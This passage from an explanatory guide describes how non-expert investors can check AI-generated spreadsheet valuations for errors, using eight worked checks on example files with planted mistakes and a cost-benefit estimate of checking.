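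Studies outside finance suggest that different AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often agree even when both are wrong, and that this agreement is stronger between more accurate models, so using two of the best models does not remove the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting did not reliably select the right answer.

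The choice of models affects how often both make the same error. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to difficult science questions. In four example pairs, when at least one model was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer between 2% and 47% of the time, depending on the pair. A user would not normally know which pairs are least likely to share errors in a valuation.

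In an invented example, two AI models each get 20% of valuations wrong, and when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer 87% of the time. The table shows how much a second opinion helps when the models' errors are unrelated and when the models are often wrong on the same valuations.

| | Unrelated errors | Related errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both models are wrong | 4% | 15% |
| Chance that the first model is wrong if they agree | 5% | 15% |
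| Chance that the first model is wrong if they disagree | 51% | 58% |

With related errors, agreement only reduces the chance that the first valuation is wrong from 20% to 15%. Disagreement raises that chance to 58% and, in this example, means that at least one model is wrong. The 87% figure comes from questions with a few fixed answers. Two models are less likely to reach the same wrong share value by chance, but they could still do so by misreading the same instruction. When a valuation depends on judgement, two models may also disagree because they chose different but reasonable discount rates.

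Averaging several forecasts has a similar limit. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the errors of three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that the errors rise and fall together perfectly. Earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people. If three forecasts have errors of the same typical size and a correlation of r, the typical error of their average is:

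error of the average = error of one forecast × √((1 + 2r) ÷ 3)

Averaging three forecasts reduces the typical error by only 8% when their errors have a correlation of 0.77, compared with 32% when the correlation is 0.2. Some of the shared error may come from events no forecaster could have predicted, and the comparison with people uses a different set of questions. Even so, three similar AI forecasts of a company's profit are much weaker evidence than three independent ones.

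### Asking a model to review its own work

A model that reviews its own work can repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error. If it reads a monthly salary as a payment due twice a month, it may check the arithmetic against that reading and find nothing wrong. Starting a new conversation removes the earlier reasoning, but the same model may still misread the instruction the same way. The agents' built-in checks in MBABench-2.0 could miss misread instructions for the same reason.

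A model might also favour its own work. Poeltl and colleagues tested this by having GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 grade workbooks, including some that Fable had built. Fable's workbooks scored 11.3 points below those of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when Sol graded them and 11.6 points below when Fable did. This small difference could be due to chance, so the test showed no sign of favouritism. But both judges had the correct solution, which makes mistakes easier to recognise, so the test does not show whether a model can find its own errors without the solution.

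The researchers also used AI to review their own reference solutions. They gave a model the instructions and the finished solution, and accepted a task only after at least two reviews had found no errors. People checked the solutions as well.

### What fixed rules can guarantee

A rule-based analysis program applies fixed tests to every formula. It always produces the same result for a given file, and it can prove that some kinds of error are absent. But a language model can describe a check convincingly even if it skipped or misread a cell.

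One simple way to find spreadsheet errors is to check for breaks in a pattern. Suppose every cell in a column should multiply the two cells to its left. The formulas refer to different rows, but a program can rewrite them all as the same instruction, "multiply the two cells to the left". If row 700 contains a hard-coded number instead, the program can flag the mismatch, however long the column is.

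A more advanced method can check a spreadsheet for all the inputs it might receive. Cheng (2026), in *A Compact Formula-Aware Spreadsheet Abstraction for Large Language Models*, describes how it works:

1. The program replaces each value with its type, such as text, date or number.
2. It works out which types each formula could receive as users change the inputs.
3. It flags any formula that could combine types in an invalid way, such as adding a word to a number.

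The program checks every possible combination of types, so a formula it does not flag is free of that kind of error. It raises some false alarms, since it may include combinations that never occur in practice. It also misses errors its rules do not test for. For example, a formula that adds debt instead of subtracting it passes because it still combines two numbers.

People and rule-based tools find different errors. Anderson also ran 11 such tools on the spreadsheet with 15 planted errors. The table shows the share of people who found each error and the tools' average score.

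| Planted error | People | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Number stored as text | 15% | 82% |
| Formula adds instead of multiplying | 38% | 55% |
| Formula leaves out a variable | 58% | 18% |
| Formula calculates in the wrong order | 57% | 9% |
| Typing mistake in the data | 32% | 0% |
| Average for all 15 errors | 37% | 27% |

A number stored as text looks normal on the screen, but Excel's SUM function skips it when adding a range of cells. If this happened to the $40m of debt in the small valuation, the result would again be $4 a share too high. A tool is more likely than a person to catch that error, but it can't detect debt that an analyst has left out altogether.

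The tools did much worse on mistakes people had made naturally. Aurigemma and Panko tested Excel's built-in error checker and a commercial tool, Spreadsheet Professional, on 44 student spreadsheets containing 97 errors. The people judging the tools knew where the errors were and gave the tools the benefit of the doubt, but both were almost useless. People, by contrast, found natural errors at about the same rate as planted ones. Someone who misunderstands a problem can write a regular formula for the wrong calculation, which gives a rule-based tool nothing to flag.

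Combining the methods may help. Cheng's program identified a spreadsheet's tables and formula patterns, then gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a summary of them. The model failed at least once in three attempts on 22 of 50 tasks without the summary, but answered 16 of those 22 correctly every time with it. Cheng's company sells this software and chose the tasks, so the result needs independent confirmation. *FinSheet-Bench* (2026) also supports leaving calculations to ordinary software. Ten AI configurations answered an average of 86% of questions correctly on the easiest financial spreadsheet but only 49% on the largest, and all ten did poorly on the same files.

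## Which checks can a non-expert carry out?

Someone who receives a spreadsheet from an AI agent has to decide how much to trust it. Grossman, Chen and Datuashvili (2026), in *Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements*, call this the problem of confidence, which also arises with spreadsheets from colleagues or students. They set five requirements for a spreadsheet: each input has its own cell, formulas do all the calculations, the formulas contain no hard-coded numbers, the cells have suitable labels, and the results are accurate. Anyone can confirm the first four by displaying the formulas in Excel. Accuracy is much harder to confirm, because people usually build a spreadsheet to answer a question that nobody has answered yet.

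Grossman and colleagues concluded that the tools they tested were unsuitable for novices, who could not judge the formulas. They mainly tested a ChatGPT extension running on GPT-4o. AI agents have improved since, but users still have no correct answer to compare the output with. The eight checks below reduce this problem without solving it. A user needs only a spreadsheet program, a calculator, the company's accounts and a few public figures, such as the share price and an official economic forecast.

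### Two files with planted errors

The example is the small valuation from the first section, which gave $14.82 a share. If the share trades at $16, an investor who received the correct file would not buy, but two faulty files would lead her to buy.

The missing-debt file lists the company's debt and cash correctly, but its last formula ignores them. It divides the value of the whole business by the number of shares:

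$178.2m ÷ 10m = $17.82

The 4% file subtracts net debt correctly but, without explanation, has cash flow growing by 4% a year after year 5 instead of 3%. The terminal value becomes $12.16m × 1.04 ÷ (0.09 − 0.04) = $252.8m, which is worth $164.3m today. Adding the five forecast years and subtracting net debt gives $176.9m, or $17.69 a share.

The two results differ by only 13 cents, but leaving out net debt is a mistake under any assumptions, while a growth rate of 4% is a questionable opinion. Checking the arithmetic would not flag the growth rate, because every sum in the 4% file is correct.

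### Check 1: Does the file answer the question?

Before opening the file, the investor writes down the company, date, currency and assumptions she asked for, and whether she wanted values per share or in total. She then compares each item with the file. This check comes first because it is quick and because misread instructions were the largest cause of wrong answers in AI-built spreadsheets.

A non-expert can also write down the question before reading the AI's output, so that they have a standard for judging it that the AI did not supply. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) watched 22 professional analysts carry out 52 checks of AI-generated analyses, 39 of which involved an error. In one task, the AI had to find how many items bought in November were later returned, but it counted the units returned instead of the number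 of different products. One analyst looked at the original data but also used the AI's explanation to work out what the answer should be, and accepted the AI's answer because it matched.

This check would expose the 4% file immediately if the investor had asked for 3% long-run growth, but not if she had left the rate to the AI, because she would have nothing to compare it with. She would catch the missing-debt file only if she noticed that it gives the value of the business instead of the value of the shares, which is what she asked for.

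For a recommendation, her list should also include when she will need the money and how much she could afford to lose. She can compare the recommendation with her list without sharing the list with the chatbot. ESMA's *Using Artificial Intelligence for Investing* (2025), a factsheet from the EU's securities regulator, advises people not to share personal details such as their financial situation with public AI tools.

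### Check 2: Do the inputs match the company's accounts?

A listed company publishes its accounts on its website and usually files them with a regulator or public register, such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission's EDGAR database. The investor should find them there herself, because a link from an AI may lead to the wrong document or not work.

She can start with the inputs that affect the result most. In this valuation, a $1m mistake in next year's cash flow changes the value by $1.78 a share, while a $1m mistake in debt changes it by 10 cents. Next year's cash flow is a forecast, so she compares it with last year's figure and asks what would explain the difference. For each figure taken from the accounts, she checks four things:

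- **Unit.** A note at the top of the page usually says whether the figures are in thousands or millions. Debt of 40,000 in thousands is $40m, but someone who reads it as millions gets $40bn.
- **Period.** Cash flow for a quarter is not cash flow for a year, and debt can change a lot between two balance sheets.
- **Sign.** Accounts often show negative numbers in brackets, which can disappear when someone copies them.
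- **Share count.** Companies issue new shares. If there are now 12m shares instead of 10m, the same $148.2m is worth only $12.35 a share.

Such slips have caused large errors at professional firms. In *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, Thorne and Collins (2026) classified 121 publicly reported spreadsheet failures since 1995 and attributed 71 of them to formula errors, data-entry slips and mistakes in moving data. In 1995, an accountant at the fund company Fidelity left out the minus sign on a $1.3bn loss. The error changed an estimated payout by about $2.6bn, and the fund had to withdraw a dividend it had promised. The collection contains mostly severe cases that reached the press, so it can't show how often such errors happen.

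Regulators mostly recommend this kind of check. The FCA advises people to ask the AI where it got its information and then verify it themselves. NASAA, the association of North American state and provincial securities regulators, tells investors to compare claims with reliable sources. This advice is good, but it would not catch either planted error. The correct debt is in the missing-debt file but isn't used, and the 4% growth rate has no source in the accounts.

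### Check 3: What do the formulas do?

The "Show Formulas" button on Excel's Formulas tab displays the formula in each cell instead of its result. The investor should first save a copy of the file and unhide any hidden rows, columns and sheets. She then looks for numbers typed where formulas should be, totals that leave out part of a column, and inputs that no formula uses.

In the missing-debt file, the last formula refers to the value of the business and the number of shares, but not to debt or cash. She can also click the debt cell and choose "Trace Dependents", which draws arrows to the formulas that use it. If no arrow appears, the debt does not affect the result.

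Grossman and colleagues asked an AI for a spreadsheet of a man's total spending on apples over a month, given the daily price and the number he bought. The AI made up plausible prices and quantities. In one attempt, it typed each day's spending as a number instead of calculating it with a formula, then added a column that multiplied that spending by the number of apples again. The daily spending adds up to about $160, but the total at the bottom was about $1,352. Displaying the formulas makes both the typed numbers and the meaningless extra column easy to see.

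A total that omits part of the data is harder to spot. Thorne and Collins describe the best-known case, a 2010 finding by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff that growth falls sharply once public debt exceeds 90% of national income. Their averaging formula left out five countries. Other researchers discovered this after obtaining the spreadsheet, and also disputed parts of the method. The investor can catch such an error by comparing the first and last cells in each total's formula with the first and last rows of the data.

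*Sarbanes-Oxley* reports that students needed about 45 minutes to inspect a spreadsheet with roughly 20 different formulas, and that people find fewer errors in longer formulas. At that speed, checking the dozen formulas in the small valuation would take about half an hour. A non-expert can't check a workbook with thousands of different formulas this way, but could ask the AI for a simpler version that fits on one sheet and repeat the checks on that.

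### Check 4: Does a separate calculation give the same result?

The investor now calculates the value herself in a blank sheet, using the inputs she has verified and without copying the AI's formulas. For this valuation, she can follow the steps in the first section.

If the full calculation is too long, she can still recalculate the last few lines. Taking the AI's own figure for the business, she subtracts net debt and divides by the number of shares:

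($178.2m − $30m) ÷ 10m = $14.82

The missing-debt file shows $17.82, so it fails the check. The difference of $3 a share, multiplied by 10m shares, is $30m. This is exactly the company's net debt, which suggests that the file didn't subtract it.

The 4% file passes because she uses the same growth rate as the AI and gets the same answer. Recalculating also won't reveal an error if she and the AI misunderstand the problem in the same way. For example, both might take cash flow after interest payments from the accounts and then subtract debt, which counts part of the lenders' claim twice.

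### Check 5: Does the file get simple cases right?

*When, why and how to test spreadsheets* (2008) argues that a reviewer who reads a spreadsheet can only give an opinion about what it will do, whereas a test shows what it does, at least in the case tested. To run a test, the investor needs a case with a known answer. Most new spreadsheets don't have one, but a discounted cash flow (DCF) model does when growth is zero.

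If the company produces $10m a year forever and buyers want a 9% return, the business must be worth:

$10m ÷ 0.09 = $111.1m

The investor sets both growth rates to zero in a copy of the file and checks the result with a simple calculation. Invested at 9%, $111.1m pays $10m a year without using up any of the original sum. Subtracting $30m of net debt and dividing by 10m shares leaves $8.11 a share. The file that omits the debt shows $11.11, again $3 too high.

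Other simple cases work the same way. The table shows what the correct file and the missing-debt file would give.

| Change to the file | Correct result | Missing-debt file |
|---|---|---|
| Both growth rates set to 0% | $8.11 | $11.11 |
| Both growth rates set to 3% | $13.67 | $16.67 |
| First year's cash flow set to zero | −$3.00 | $0.00 |
| Debt raised from $40m to $50m | Falls by $1.00 | No change |

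The second row uses the terminal value formula for the whole life of the business, $10m ÷ (0.09 − 0.03) = $166.7m. This test catches some errors that the zero-growth test misses. Suppose a file calculates the terminal value from year 5's cash flow when it should use year 6's. With no growth, the two cash flows are identical and the file correctly shows $8.11. With 3% growth, it shows $13.30 instead of $13.67.

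The 4% file passes all four tests if its growth rate is an ordinary input, because each test either replaces that rate or does not depend on it. But if the AI typed 4% directly into the terminal value formula, setting the growth inputs to zero would not change it, and the file would show $14.41 instead of $8.11.

Grossman and colleagues warn that trivial tests, such as setting every input to zero or one, can reveal certain errors but cannot prove that a spreadsheet is accurate. According to *Comprehensive review for common types of errors using spreadsheets* (2019), people who change a few formulas and look at the results often become too confident that their spreadsheets are correct.

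### Check 6: Which assumptions decide the answer?

The investor restores the original inputs and changes one assumption at a time. If she changed two at once, she could not tell how much each one mattered. In the correct file, the results are:

| Assumption | Lower value | Higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate (9%) | 8%: $18.42 | 10%: $12.26 |
| Growth after year 5 (3%) | 2%: $12.77 | 4%: $17.69 |
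| Growth to year 5 (5%) | 4%: $14.24 | 6%: $15.43 |
| First year's cash flow ($10m) | $9m: $13.04 | $11m: $16.61 |

At a price of $16, a one-percentage-point change in the discount rate or in growth after year 5 changes whether the share looks cheap, but the same change in growth over the next five years does not. She can therefore spend the rest of her time checking the discount rate and the growth rate after year 5.

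It is also the first check that casts doubt on the 4% file if she let the AI choose the growth rate. Lowering the rate to 3% reduces the value from $17.69 to $14.82, so her decision to buy depends on a number the AI did not justify. The check cannot show which rate is right. Changing one assumption at a time may also understate the uncertainty, because several can be wrong at once. With a 10% discount rate and 2% long-run growth, the value falls to $10.77.

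She can also reverse the calculation to find the growth rate that makes the value equal to the price. At a price of $16, that rate is about 3.5% a year after year 5. A non-expert may find it easier to judge whether this growth rate is plausible than whether the company is worth $148m.

### Check 7: Do outside figures make the result plausible?

Apart from the comparison with the accounts, the checks so far use the file itself or the investor's own request. This check needs figures that the AI did not produce.

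A non-expert can compare the AI's long-run growth rate with an official growth forecast for the whole economy. A company that grew faster than the economy forever would eventually become larger than the economy. The forecast must include inflation if the AI's cash flows do, and exclude it if they don't. If the forecast is 3.5%, the AI's 4% is too high for a growth rate that never ends, while 3% would be possible.

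A non-expert can use the market price to check the scale of a valuation. At $16 a share, 10m shares are worth $160m. A valuation of $148.2m is close to that, but one of $1.5bn would be a reason to look for a wrong unit or share count before concluding that the share is a bargain. The price cannot confirm the valuation, because the valuation is meant to test whether the price is wrong.

Comparing a result with what was expected can expose errors that nobody was looking for. Thorne and Collins report that in 2026 Sutter County in California received about $105m in state education money instead of $25m, because one row had shifted in a spreadsheet. The county found the error because it noticed the extra money. In the study by Gu and colleagues, an analyst thought 2,800 flights a day sounded like a lot, and the AI had in fact counted booking rows instead of flights.

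People seem to check outside sources less often than they use other checks. Spivak, Krishna and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who make charts and other data visualisations with AI for *Vibe Analysis*. Eight said they looked for visible errors, five spot-checked individual figures, and five checked summary figures such as the lowest and highest values. Only two mentioned checking trusted outside sources. The 4% file has no visible error, so most of these checks would not expose the problem.

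Comparing an AI valuation with an analyst's target price is a weaker check than it appears. In *Errors and questionable judgments in analysts' DCF models*, Green, Hand and Zhang examined 120 DCF valuations from US brokers' reports in 2012 and 2013. They estimated that the typical valuation had three errors of theory or execution and four questionable judgements. Correcting a major error changed the valuations by between −2% and 14% on average, depending on the error. An AI valuation that agrees with an analyst's could still be wrong, especially if the AI used the analyst's report.

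### Check 8: What is still unverified?

Finally, the investor lists what her decision depends on that she has not been able to confirm. For the correct file, the list might be:

- Cash flow will grow by 5% a year until year 5.
- A 9% return is enough for the risk of this company.
- The company has no large obligations apart from its debt, such as pensions or a lawsuit.
- Next year's $10m is a normal amount and not the result of a single good contract.

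She then marks each item that could change her decision. She already knows from check 6 that the discount rate could change it, but a modest change in growth to year 5 would not. For obligations, she can search the notes to the accounts for words such as "pension", "lease" and "contingent", though she may not know every term to look for. If several marked items remain, she has a reason to invest less or not at all, even if the file has passed every other check.

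### What the checks find and how long they take

The times below are rough estimates for this small valuation. Nobody has measured them.

| Check | What it finds | What it misses | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Question | Misread instructions | Choices that the request left to the AI | 10 |
| 2. Inputs | Invented, outdated or wrongly scaled figures | Correct figures that the formulas ignore | 45 |
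| 3. Formulas | Hard-coded numbers, incomplete totals, unused inputs | A consistent formula for the wrong method | 30 |
| 4. Recalculation | Arithmetic errors, missing steps | Misunderstandings that the user shares with the AI | 35 |
| 5. Simple cases | Missing steps, fixed numbers, wrong timing | Errors that disappear in the simple case | 15 |
| 6. One change at a time | Assumptions that decide the answer | Which value is right | 15 |
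| 7. Outside figures | Implausible assumptions, errors of scale | Plausible errors, errors that the outside source shares | 20 |
| 8. Unverified items | Remaining reasons for doubt | Risks the user has never heard of | 10 |

The checks take three hours in total. An investor with less time could do check 1, recalculate the last line and run the zero-growth test in under half an hour. These steps would catch the missing debt but not the 4% growth rate. If any check fails, she should correct the file or ask the AI to do so, then repeat the checks, because a correction can introduce a new error.

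Even people who know the subject spend a noticeable share of their time checking AI output. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) cites a study of 21 programmers who spent an average of 22.4% of their sessions thinking about and verifying an AI tool's suggestions.

### Has anyone tested such a procedure?

No published trial appears to have tested whether a list of checks like this helps non-experts find errors in AI-built valuations, though there is evidence for some individual steps, such as inspecting formulas. Gu and colleagues recommend quick sanity checks because the analysts they watched found them useful. However, they did not compare people who used the checks with people who didn't, and all their participants had experience of data analysis.

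The closest study to a trial of non-expert checks is *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026), which tested an agent that stops after each important step, explains what it did and lets the user correct it. Sixteen people used both this agent and an ordinary one. Sabouri and colleagues report that users of the step-by-step agent caught errors they would have missed by reviewing only the finished file, and felt that they had helped to produce the result. Most investors do not have this software, and the study did not test a set of checks on a finished file.

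An earlier part of the same research gives some support for a fixed list. Eight people tried a prototype, and although most used spreadsheets daily, they were often unsure what to question. All of them wanted something like a "second pair of eyes". *It's like a rubber duck that talks back* (Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues, 2024) also found that verifying results was difficult for the 15 people who analysed data with Microsoft's Bing Chat. With a list, people know where to look, but these studies do not show that they would then recognise an error.

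### How much doubt remains after a file passes

A file that passes the checks can still be wrong. How likely this is depends on p, the share of files that are wrong to begin with, and d, the share of wrong files that the checks catch. If the checks never reject a correct file, the chance that a file which passes is wrong is:

p × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − p × d)

For p, 0.41 is a reasonable starting point, because the best agent in the MBABench-2.0 test had at least one wrong answer in 41% of tasks rated Medium or harder. For d, 0.6 is only an illustration, since no trial has measured it. Out of 100 files, 41 are then wrong and the checks catch about 25 of them. The other 75 pass, and 16 of those are wrong:

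0.41 × 0.4 ÷ (1 − 0.41 × 0.6) = 22%

The checks roughly halve the risk, from 41% to 22%. The result depends heavily on how good the checker is:

| Share of wrong files caught (d) | Chance that a file which passes is wrong |
|---|---|
| 0% (no checks) | 41% |
| 20% | 36% |
| 40% | 29% |
| 60% | 22% |
| 80% | 12% |

*The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* reports that people with moderate Excel skills find 50% to 80% of planted errors. Panko, using data from software inspections, estimates that one person working alone finds 20% to 40% of errors. Both ranges are shares of individual errors, so a file with several errors gives the checker several chances to notice that something is wrong. If the only error is a poor assumption, a non-expert may have almost no chance of noticing it.

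The remaining risk also depends on the starting risk, p. For a simple calculation with clear instructions, p might be 10%, and the same checks would reduce the risk to about 4%. If the AI also had to find its own data, p could be higher than 41%, because MBABench-2.0 supplied the inputs.

False alarms make the checks less useful. If the investor also rejects one in five correct files, perhaps because of mistakes in her own calculations, she discards about 12 of the 59, and the chance that a file which passes is wrong rises to 26%. When her result differs from the AI's, she should therefore find out why before deciding which one to reject.

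### When checking is worth the time

Checking pays when the loss it is likely to prevent exceeds its cost:

p × d × loss avoided > cost of checking

Suppose that acting on a wrong file would cost the investor $2,000. This figure is an illustration, like the value of d. The checks are then worth:

0.41 × 0.6 × $2,000 = $492

At the $25 an hour assumed in an earlier example, three hours of the investor's time are worth $75, so checking is clearly worthwhile when the error would lose her $2,000. That loss is usually much smaller than the amount she invests. On the earlier purchase of 500 shares at $16, she overpaid by $590, so the checks would have been worth $145. If she spends only $1,000 on the shares, she overpays by about $74 and the checks are worth $18, less than her time. With these figures, the full procedure is worthwhile for purchases above roughly $4,100.

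The calculation probably overstates the benefit, because many errors are too small to change a decision to buy. But a non-expert who learns to check one valuation will need less time for the next.

For small sums, she could do only the quick checks, or she could buy a broad, low-cost index fund instead. With the fund, she wouldn't need a valuation, so her result would not depend on whether an AI had subtracted one company's debt. She would still have to check the fund's fees and holdings, and she could still lose money if the market fell.

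If the file passes her checks but the decision depends on an assumption she cannot judge, such as the discount rate here, it makes sense to invest less. Halving the purchase halves the possible loss if the assumption is wrong, but also the gain if it is right. A smaller purchase takes just as long to check, so it is better to decide how much she might invest before she starts checking.

A professional is worth paying when the sum is large, or when the decision is hard to reverse or depends on tax or pension rules she does not know. ESMA advises investors to consider using authorised professionals for decisions that could affect their financial well-being. If a professional caught 90% of wrong files instead of 60%, and an error would cost $20,000, the extra protection would be worth 0.41 × 0.3 × $20,000 = $2,460. With $2,000 at risk, it would be worth only $246, which may not cover the fee.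 Brokers' valuations contain errors too, so she should ask the professional to explain the discount and long-run growth rates and say what would change the conclusion.
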